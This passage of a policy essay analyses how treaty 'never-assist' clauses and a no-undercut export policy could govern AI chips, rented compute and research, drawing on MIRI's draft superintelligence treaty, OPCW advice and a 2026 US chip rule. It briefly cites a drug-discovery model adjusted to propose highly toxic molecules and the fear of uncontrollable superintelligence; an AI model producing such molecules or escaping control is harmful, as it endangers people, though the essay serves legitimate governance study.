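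The clause would also have the same limits for AI as for chemicals. The help must contribute significantly, so providing a chatbot that a weapons programme's clerks use to write letters would not count, just as providing their office chairs would not. Nor is it enough for the supplier to know that its product *could* be misused, since anyone who offers a good chemistry model knows that. The clause applies to private companies through national criminal law. An American prosecutor would have to prove that a cloud company knew about the weapon, while a prosecutor in Kiribati could rely on recklessness.

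The OPCW's main statement on AI so far deals more with outreach than with legal duties. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a 15-member advisory group, makes 16 recommendations, none of which mentions the never-assist clause. The group describes a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and got tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons. It also discusses cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet. Someone who combined such a laboratory with an AI design tool could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any precursors. Officials who monitor only purchases of chemicals and equipment would then miss part of the activity.

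The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and to warn them about the risks. It is particularly concerned about tools that anyone can use without an identity check. It also proposes a list of warning signs, such as unusual queries and anonymised access. None of this would bind companies, but a company that had been warned would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't understood what a customer was doing.

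### The fullest draft so far

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone has worked out how to do so safely. They fear that the makers of a superintelligence could not control it and that it could cause human extinction.

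The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can measure:

- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- It prohibits further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP.
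- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

These limits are low. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. (The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic and less efficient use of the chips.)

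The chip limit is partly a guess. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), the working draft set it at eight H100s in August 2025. *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It), a parallel version of the text, sets it at 16 and notes that this is twice the number the accompanying book called clearly safe. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

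Under the draft, a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. This would make a supplier's position much clearer, because the supplier would only have to know that the run exceeded the limits and was unauthorised, without guessing what the developer intended.

Under the export rules, sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved and sales to non-parties refused. Sales of chipmaking equipment to non-parties would also normally be refused, and even a party could buy the equipment only if the United States and China both agreed. Like the Convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade, these rules give outsiders a commercial reason to join.

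The draft is less clear about whether non-parties may rent chips. Article I denies them the right to "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and a customer who rents chips arguably operates them. But the commentary on Article VI says that non-parties could still use chips in a member's data centre over the internet, under monitoring. A final treaty would have to settle this, since a cloud company needs to know whether it may accept customers from non-parties.

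### Helping to enforce a ban

Scher and colleagues model their Article I on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they consider a promise not to help others too weak a safeguard against superintelligence. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and they think the world could not afford even one such failure with superintelligence. Each party to their agreement therefore "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent states that haven't joined from developing superintelligence.

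This duty differs from the never-assist clause, which a state can comply with by refusing to deal with violators. A duty to help enforcement depends on what other parties decide to do, so a state cannot know in advance what it will have to accept. Suppose a non-party begins a prohibited training run, and party X tries to stop a shipment of chips passing through party Y's airport. Y has nothing to do with the sale. If Y refuses to hold the aircraft, the draft doesn't settle whether Y has impeded X or merely declined to help. It also leaves room to argue over whether X's measure was "reasonable".

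The word "or" weakens the duty considerably, because a party can choose the lesser option of staying out of the way. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the draft does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on outsiders. Even staying out of the way could be demanding, because Article XII allows cyber operations and military strikes against AI facilities as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence, which it extends to pre-emptive attacks. That is a contested reading of the UN Charter, and the parties' promises to one another would not affect the Charter rights of a state that never joined the agreement.

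The draft's only true never-assist clause covers research. Under Article VIII, parties may not "assist, encourage, or share" research that the agreement's technical body has banned. The article's examples include funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and providing chips. As with the Schedules, an official list would set out what the clause covers.

The bans on research and large training runs may not stop a party from paying for a 10^25 FLOP training run in a non-party state. If the run uses only well-known methods, it may involve no banned research, and the ban on large training runs covers only those that a party conducts itself or permits within its jurisdiction. Article I also forbids "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which probably covers the payment, but a general never-assist clause would remove the doubt.

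### Three possible clauses

Each of the following clauses would begin, "Each party undertakes never to assist, encourage or induce anyone to ...":

- **System clause:** "... develop or deploy artificial superintelligence."
- **Compute clause:** "... carry out an unauthorised training run of more than 10^24 FLOP."
- **Use clause:** "... use an AI system to make a chemical or biological weapon, or to attack critical infrastructure."

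The weapons part of the use clause mostly repeats existing law, though it would close the Biological Weapons Convention's gap on advice to terrorist groups. The infrastructure part would add more to existing law. MIRI suggests that the United States and China could begin with a joint commitment not to use AI to attack infrastructure.

Five cases show how these clauses would work if national law applied them to companies and individuals, and if a supplier violated them only when it knew its help would serve the prohibited act.

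1. A chip company sells 1,000 H100s to a firm in a non-party state.
2. A cloud company rents 1,000 H100s to a foreign customer for a month.
3. A developer publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty took effect.
4. A university publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third.
5. An engineer services a lithography machine in a non-party's chip factory.

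| Case | System clause | Compute clause | Use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Too little: the seller can't tell what the buyer will create | Too little if the buyer hides its plans | Too little: the chips have no particular use |
| Rented compute | Too little, for the same reason | Works best here, but also catches harmless runs | Too little unless the company examines the work |
| Published weights | Too little: the model isn't superintelligent | Too little: the training is over | Too little, or too much if foreseeable misuse counts |
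| Published research | Too little, or too much if any progress counts | Too little: the method helps people stay under the limit | Catches only research that the authors know will serve an attack |
| Servicing | Too little: the link is remote | Too little: the link is still remote | Almost never applies |

The system clause fails because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Negotiators could widen the clause to cover anything that "materially advances" towards superintelligence, but then it would cover too much. Publishing a paper on training methods, selling a chip and repairing a machine all advance AI a little, and the clause wouldn't set a threshold. The draft agreement deals with this by treating any run that exceeds the compute limit as having a forbidden aim, which in effect turns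 the system clause into a compute clause.

A compute clause suits cloud companies because they already measure what they sell. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of rated speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. But if the customer divides the run equally among four companies, each sees only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the treaty would also have to make customers declare the whole run. The clause would also cover a large model that only steers cars, so the draft lets its technical body authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe.

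The chip sale is harder to judge because the seller knows that the buyer could exceed the limit within a month, but doesn't know whether it will. The buyer may only want to run existing models. If the ability to exceed the limit were enough, the clause would prohibit nearly every large sale. Thiodiglycol raises the same problem. The draft's presumption against exports to non-parties is simpler to apply, since an official can refuse the licence without deciding what the seller knew.

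The research case shows a more basic weakness in the compute clause. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty forbids training it. With the university's new method, it takes only about 7 × 10^23. Anyone can now train an equally capable model without breaking the 10^24 limit. The university has defeated the purpose of the prohibition without assisting a prohibited act. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research.

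All three clauses are hard to apply to the publication of model weights. The draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, and it sets the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training to prevent major improvements to them. The use clause would apply if the developer knew that a particular weapons programme was waiting for the model, but developers usually know only that some of the people who download a model may be malicious. If that were enough, publishing any model that is good at chemistry might be a breach. A rule requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, as the OPCW group suggests for synthesis tools, would be more workable because nobody would have to prove assistance.

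The draft's export rule controls chipmaking equipment that a party "sells or transfers", which covers a new machine and probably its spare parts. It doesn't clearly cover repairs to a machine the factory already owns, and routine repairs would not count as banned research. Without repairs, though, a factory will eventually make fewer chips. Adding the word "services" to the export rule would do more to close this gap than any of the three never-assist clauses.

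### What would a cloud company have to know?

If a new customer rents 1,000 H100s through an intermediary and won't explain what they are for, the cloud company's obligations depend on the state of mind the clause requires for a violation.

If the clause requires *intent*, the company has to do almost nothing to comply. It could even serve a customer who announced an unlawful training run, as long as its only aim was to collect the rent.

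If *knowledge* is enough, the company must stop once it learns what the customer is doing. Under the compute clause, it would learn a good deal from preparing the bill, which would show about 700,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour). That wouldn't prove a violation, because a business can use as many chip-hours running an existing model for its own customers. But training requires far more communication between chips, so the company could often tell the difference from its network traffic. Under the use clause, a company that never looks at its customers' work could easily remain unaware of a planned attack.

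A *recklessness* standard would require the company to act on warning signs it notices, such as the customer's silence and the presence of an intermediary. For chemistry, the list of indicators that the OPCW's advisers want would help companies recognise such signs and make it less believable that a company had missed them. But a recklessness standard wouldn't oblige a company to look for them.

A *duty to inquire* would require a company to verify who a customer was before renting out chips, ask what the chips were for and whether the customer was renting more elsewhere, and keep the answers. The duty could exempt most small customers if it began at the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 7,000 chip-hours. It would still affect many ordinary businesses, since a firm running a customer-service chatbot on 16 chips would pass that level in 18 days.

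The never-assist clause should probably cover only knowing assistance, and a separate rule should impose the duty to inquire. A cloud company that skipped its checks could then be fined for that without being treated as an accomplice to its customer's actions. The Convention similarly separates the ban on assistance in Article I(1)(d) from the preventive duties in Articles VI and VII. The draft agreement's never-assist clause does not require knowledge or intent. Under a strict reading, a lecturer at a state university who taught a method without knowing it was banned could put the country in breach.

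### Chilled research and lost benefits

That lecturer illustrates the most serious objection to a broad clause. Scientists who can't tell whether their work will be banned may avoid the whole area, including the harmless parts. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but methods often spread from one application to others. The Convention restricts chemists much less, since they may study and publish on toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes.

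Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute cannot last without such a ban, because compute requirements fall threefold each year. The transformer alone cut them about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues also propose an office that would tell researchers whether their work was allowed.

The argument that a compute limit needs a research ban is sound, but it doesn't show that the ban would work. Scher calls verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points. The precedents are also weaker than they look. The limits that biologists accepted on some genetic experiments at the 1975 Asilomar conference were voluntary. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.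 A never-assist clause for research would also be hard to enforce against private advice, where it would matter most, because inspectors can read published papers but would rarely hear what one researcher told another.

The other objection is that the world would lose the benefits of better AI. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would rule out new general models as large as many that people already use, and Scher acknowledges that people expect a great deal from AI. The drafters reply that existing models would remain available, that the exceptions would allow useful specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss.

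If the chance is really that high and a halt would remove most of it, few benefits could outweigh it. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or who expects a halt to fail or to provoke a war, will reach the opposite conclusion. The use clause avoids this dispute, because governments can agree that nobody should help a poisoner without sharing a view of superintelligence. It would therefore be the easiest of the three clauses to negotiate, but would also place the fewest new duties on chip suppliers.

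## What would a no-undercut policy for AI chips require, and what exists now?

No group of governments yet does for AI chips what the Australia Group does for chemicals. The United States has its own detailed export rules, which it extended in November 2026 to chips that customers rent rather than buy. A US-led coalition called Pax Silica has agreed on broad categories of technology to protect, but its members have not agreed to tell one another which customers they refuse. A no-undercut policy would require members to share those refusals and to consult before supplying a customer that another member has refused.

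### The US rule of November 2026

For years, a company that couldn't get a licence to buy American AI chips could rent them in a third country. US officials concluded in 2009 that the export regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

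The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap by regulating the chips behind the service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a firm needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will serve a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of the chain of owners, is based in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. Officials judge applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt.

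The duty continues after the chips are sold. Suppose a Japanese start-up rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Osaka, and a Chinese company then buys the start-up. The chips haven't moved, but the data centre's owner or operator now needs a US licence because the customer has a Chinese parent. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements are contestable.

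The rule has at least two gaps. The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work as a unified whole, so a Chinese customer could apparently stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies. The licence requirement applies to chips that leave the United States, or that change hands or are put to a different use abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover a data centre on American soil.

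A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. Buyers with a US-based ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports.

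The rule also removes the export classification for model weights. The Biden administration introduced that classification in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing framework that was never enforced.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a coalition to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. According to the think tank ITIF (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. The EU joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission describes the declaration as a political statement with no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026).

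A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration at length, based on the US State Department's release. The signatories agreed on the need to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". The first category includes goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The second includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups,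 including one on security and resilience.

None of this amounts to an export-control regime. The release, as Times of Oman reports it, mentions no licensing requirement, no shared list of items and no exchange of information about denied licenses. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) calls the declaration political cooperation, with no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) finds no unified control list and no binding joint restrictions on exports to China.

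观察者网 also cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. A Chinese commentary on 25 November still referred to the United States and nine participants, so the additional signatures remain unconfirmed.

China objected at once. Its spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). Mao announced no countermeasures. A Science and Technology Daily commentary of 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of a market.

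### What is missing

| Feature | Australia Group | US rule | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common list | Five lists, which members write into their own laws | A US list that also covers many foreign-made chips | Broad categories, no list of items |
| Shared risk factors | Yes, in the Guidelines | US tests of the customer's home country, its ultimate parent and the destination | None for judging a buyer |
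| Denial notices | Members report refusals to one another | None | None |
| Consultation | Required before licensing an essentially identical export | None | None |
| Catch-all control | Yes, for unlisted goods that may serve a weapon | None added, since the data-centre control covers only listed items | None |

The US rule is stricter than the Australia Group's Guidelines in some ways, because it still applies to a chip after delivery and takes into account who owns the customer. But it is one country's law, and the United States enforces it abroad by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau will consider import restrictions, tighter licensing and other penalties for those countries.

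The two US initiatives have little to do with each other, as Singapore's position shows. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as a trusted partner on 15 November, and on the same day the bureau released a rule naming it as a diversion risk. Members of the Australia Group at least start from the same list and risk factors.

Six of the ten signatories (the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) already belong to the Australia Group, so their licensing offices have experience with denial notices for chemicals. The proposed working group on security would be an obvious place to start exchanging similar notices for chips.

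### Where could members undercut one another?

Undercutting is hardest for finished chips. US law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps this reach worldwide. It also doesn't exempt a chip built into a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value, if the seller knows of a prohibited use. If the United States refuses to license a sale of Nvidia chips, a Korean or Emirati licence for the same chips doesn't make the sale lawful under US law. A no-undercut policy would therefore add fairly little for finished chips, except those that US law doesn't cover.

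The most advanced lithography machines come from the Dutch firm ASML, and the United States has long had to persuade other governments to align their licensing of chipmaking equipment with its own. The Netherlands had joined the Pax Silica coalition by June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but it wasn't among the first ten signatories in San Francisco. Neither was Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan only as a guest. A no-undercut policy that included neither would leave out the two most important places in the supply chain.

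AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. South Korean firms are among its few makers. The new data-centre control doesn't cover this memory, which makes sense for a rule about running data centres, since a customer can't train a model on memory alone. But if one country refuses to supply a chip designer, the designer could look for the memory in another.

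Rented compute is the easiest to undercut, because many countries have data centres and most don't require a licence to serve a foreign customer. A government that doesn't require a licence can't refuse one, so it has no denial to report. The members would first have to require a licence, or at least advance notice, for large rentals.

### Defining "essentially identical"

The central rule could closely follow the Australia Group's. A member that knows of another member's denial would not allow an essentially identical supply until it had consulted that member. The hard part is deciding what counts as essentially identical. The following definitions would cover the main goods.

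| Supply | What counts as essentially identical | Who counts as the same customer | How long a denial lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Any listed chips, whatever their model or maker | The end user and companies with the same ultimate parent | Three years |
| Machines and memory | Any machine for the same production step, with its parts, software and repairs; any listed high-bandwidth memory | The factory or chip designer and its owners | Five years |
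| Rented compute | Any use of listed chips over a network | Anyone who can use the capacity, and its ultimate parent | One year |

The Australia Group compares the specifications of two pieces of equipment. This comparison would be too narrow for chips, because a manufacturer can release a slightly different model every year and a customer can replace one fast chip with several slower ones. Adding up total processing performance (TPP) across all chip models avoids both problems. However, TPP ignores memory, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained AI model.

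Quantity should matter for chips, though it doesn't for chemicals. A company refused 1,000 chips may still need a few for ordinary work, and officials would waste time consulting about them. The policy could let members sell a refused customer up to 250,000 TPP, about 16 H100s, without consultation. This limit would have to apply to the customer's total purchases from all members, or the customer could buy 16 chips in each of ten countries.

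A no-undercut policy needs to define identical machines by what a factory can do with them. A chipmaker that can't get the newest lithography machine can sometimes print fine circuits with an older one by exposing the same layer several times. If only the same model counted as identical, a refusal to sell the newest machine would not lead to consultation about the older one. The definition also needs to cover parts and repairs, because they may let a factory get much more production out of the machines it already owns.

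For rented compute, the US threshold measures only how much capacity a customer can use at once. Time matters as well. A customer that rents 750 H100s, just under the threshold, and runs them for a year at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed performs

750 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is over nine times the limit for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. A better unit would be TPP multiplied by hours of use. The allowance for a refused customer could then equal 250,000 TPP running for a year, or about 2.2 billion TPP-hours. A customer with 1,000 H100s would use that up in six days.

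A no-undercut policy would also have to treat the three kinds of supply as identical where they meet the same need. Otherwise a customer who couldn't buy chips could rent them, and a chip designer who couldn't buy finished chips could order memory to make its own.

### How long a denial lasts, and what happens when a company changes hands

The Australia Group's published policy sets no time limit on a denial. The EU's arms export rules, which also require consultation, set a limit of three years. A time limit stops the records from filling up with old denials.

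But in AI, the customer benefits as time passes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 760 H100s will be able to do in three years what takes about 20,000 today. An order that a government refused as dangerous would therefore be more useful to the customer by the time the denial expired. The government that issued the denial should be able to renew it by giving a current reason. Denials for machines should last longer, because a company that plans a factory over several years can wait out a short one. A year may be enough for rented compute, since the supplier can keep watching the customer and stop the service.

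A no-undercut policy needs rules for changes of ownership. If a refused company buys another firm, the denial should cover that firm from the day of the purchase. If the refused company is sold, the denial should stay in place until the government that issued it is satisfied that the old owners have really given up control, because lifting it automatically would encourage sham sales.

The ultimate-parent test can also miss a joint venture in which a refused company holds 40 per cent of the shares but uses most of the computing power. For rented compute, access is a better test than ownership. The US rule already moves in this direction. It covers both direct and indirect access, and data centres are expected to look for indirect control of their customers.

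### A refused buyer turns to the cloud

Suppose a company in Thailand applies to buy 1,000 H100s, and the United States refuses because the company won't identify who will use them. The company then asks a Japanese cloud provider to rent it the same number of H100s, which total 15.8 million TPP.

Under the present rules, the provider needs a US licence only if it knows that the service is for a company that is based, or has a parent, in China or another embargoed country. The customer appears to be Thai. The Japanese government has no agreed way of learning about the US refusal, and nobody has to consult anyone. After that refusal, the customer gets the same computing power from a US ally.

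Under a no-undercut policy, the United States would send the other members a notice of the refusal with the company's name, its known owners, the quantity refused and the reason. The Japanese provider would have to notify its government before serving a new customer above a set size. A Japanese official would find the match and contact Washington, and the service could not begin until the two governments had talked. A deadline of ten working days would keep a slow reply from blocking the service. Japan would still make the final decision.

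Japan's decision should depend largely on why American officials refused the sale. If they feared that the buyer would resell the chips, renting might solve the problem, since the chips would stay in a guarded building in Japan. Japan could then reasonably approve the service, perhaps with monthly reports on who used it. If they worried about what the unnamed users would train, keeping the chips in Japan would not help, and Japan should refuse unless the customer named the users. Consultation is more useful here than an automatic ban, because the sale and the rental provide the same computing power but may carry different risks.

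A more careful customer would rent 250 H100s from each of four companies in four countries. Each company would see under 4 million TPP, a third of the US threshold. To catch this, members would have to add up what a refused customer uses everywhere, which means sharing approvals as well as denials. Companies resisted that in the chemical trade because it reveals their customers to competitors. The policy could limit this exposure by requiring reports only on customers with a current denial, and by having governments match the reports so that cloud companies never see the list.

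The Thai company might be honest, and a single mistaken refusal could then delay its work in every member country. This would harm it more than a refusal usually harms a chemical buyer, because few suppliers outside the group can match the best AI chips. The company should at least learn the general reason for the refusal and have a chance to correct any mistake.

### Chipmakers outside the group

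Huawei, which designs AI chips in China, is the clearest example of a seller that a no-undercut policy would not bind. If Huawei could fill the whole of a refused order just as quickly with comparable chips, members would lose the sale and gain no safety, as in the game with an outside seller.

Members still have some influence over what Huawei can offer. As long as Huawei and its manufacturers need foreign machines, repairs or memory, a no-undercut policy for those goods limits how many chips they can make. This is a better reason for the policy than its effect on finished American chips. That influence is temporary, because every refusal gives China another reason to develop its own machines and memory.

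Members could also regulate Huawei's chips on their own territory. If the duty to notify large rentals applied to any advanced chips, a data centre in Qatar would have the same obligations whether it used Huawei's chips or Nvidia's. US export law can't easily do this because it works mainly through American technology, but Qatar's government has authority over any data centre in the country.

Members could test whether refusals still hinder anyone by recording what each refused customer did next, including how many chips it got from suppliers outside the group, how fast those chips were and how long they took to arrive. If most refused customers had comparable computing power within a few months, the policy would be costing members sales while doing little to hinder those customers.

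### Preventing catastrophe or holding back a rival?

Members of the Australia Group disagree about particular buyers, but they agree that nobody should make chemical weapons. The governments that would join a no-undercut policy for chips have no similar agreement. Some may want to stop terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, and others may want to keep China's AI companies behind. A government that shares only the first aim has little reason to give up a sale to advance the second.

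Good evidence suggests that rivalry is a large part of the American aim. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, asked in testimony "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", according to New India Abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes a coalition to compete with China. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The November rule also points to rivalry, because it selects customers by where their parent company is based and exempts American-owned buyers in the five countries with a diversion risk.

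The bureau also gives reasons that other governments could share. It lists more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the dangers of giving certain states advanced computing power. Many governments already accept that AI carries international risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from 10 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. But the bureau mixes these reasons with its other reasons, and 观察者网 reports worries in some EU countries that Washington's rules are too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate. According to Tao, France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

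Governments with different aims can respect some of one another's refusals, but they need an agreed set of grounds. The policy could require members to consult before selling to a customer another member has refused, but only if the refusal was based on a risk of chemical or biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or diversion to an undeclared user. The United States could still refuse a sale to slow a competitor, but it could not ask the Netherlands or Japan to consult before making that sale. Members would also have to apply the grounds to customers from every country, including their own.

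This reply is reasonable, but it depends on members reporting honestly. "Diversion" is vague enough to cover a refusal made for commercial reasons, and a secret intelligence report is hard for an ally to check. The opposite problem has already occurred with chemicals. The State Department left 27 denials unreported because it classed them under other concerns. Members could reduce the temptation to mislabel denials by publishing how many they issue on each ground and how often a consultation changes the result.

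The narrower policy would also be less useful to Washington, since many of its refusals to Chinese companies would probably fall outside the agreed grounds. The other members would benefit from the narrower scope because they could cooperate on the dangers they recognise without joining a general effort to contain China. They could also defend the policy more easily to the many countries that already regard suppliers' groups as a way of keeping technology from them.
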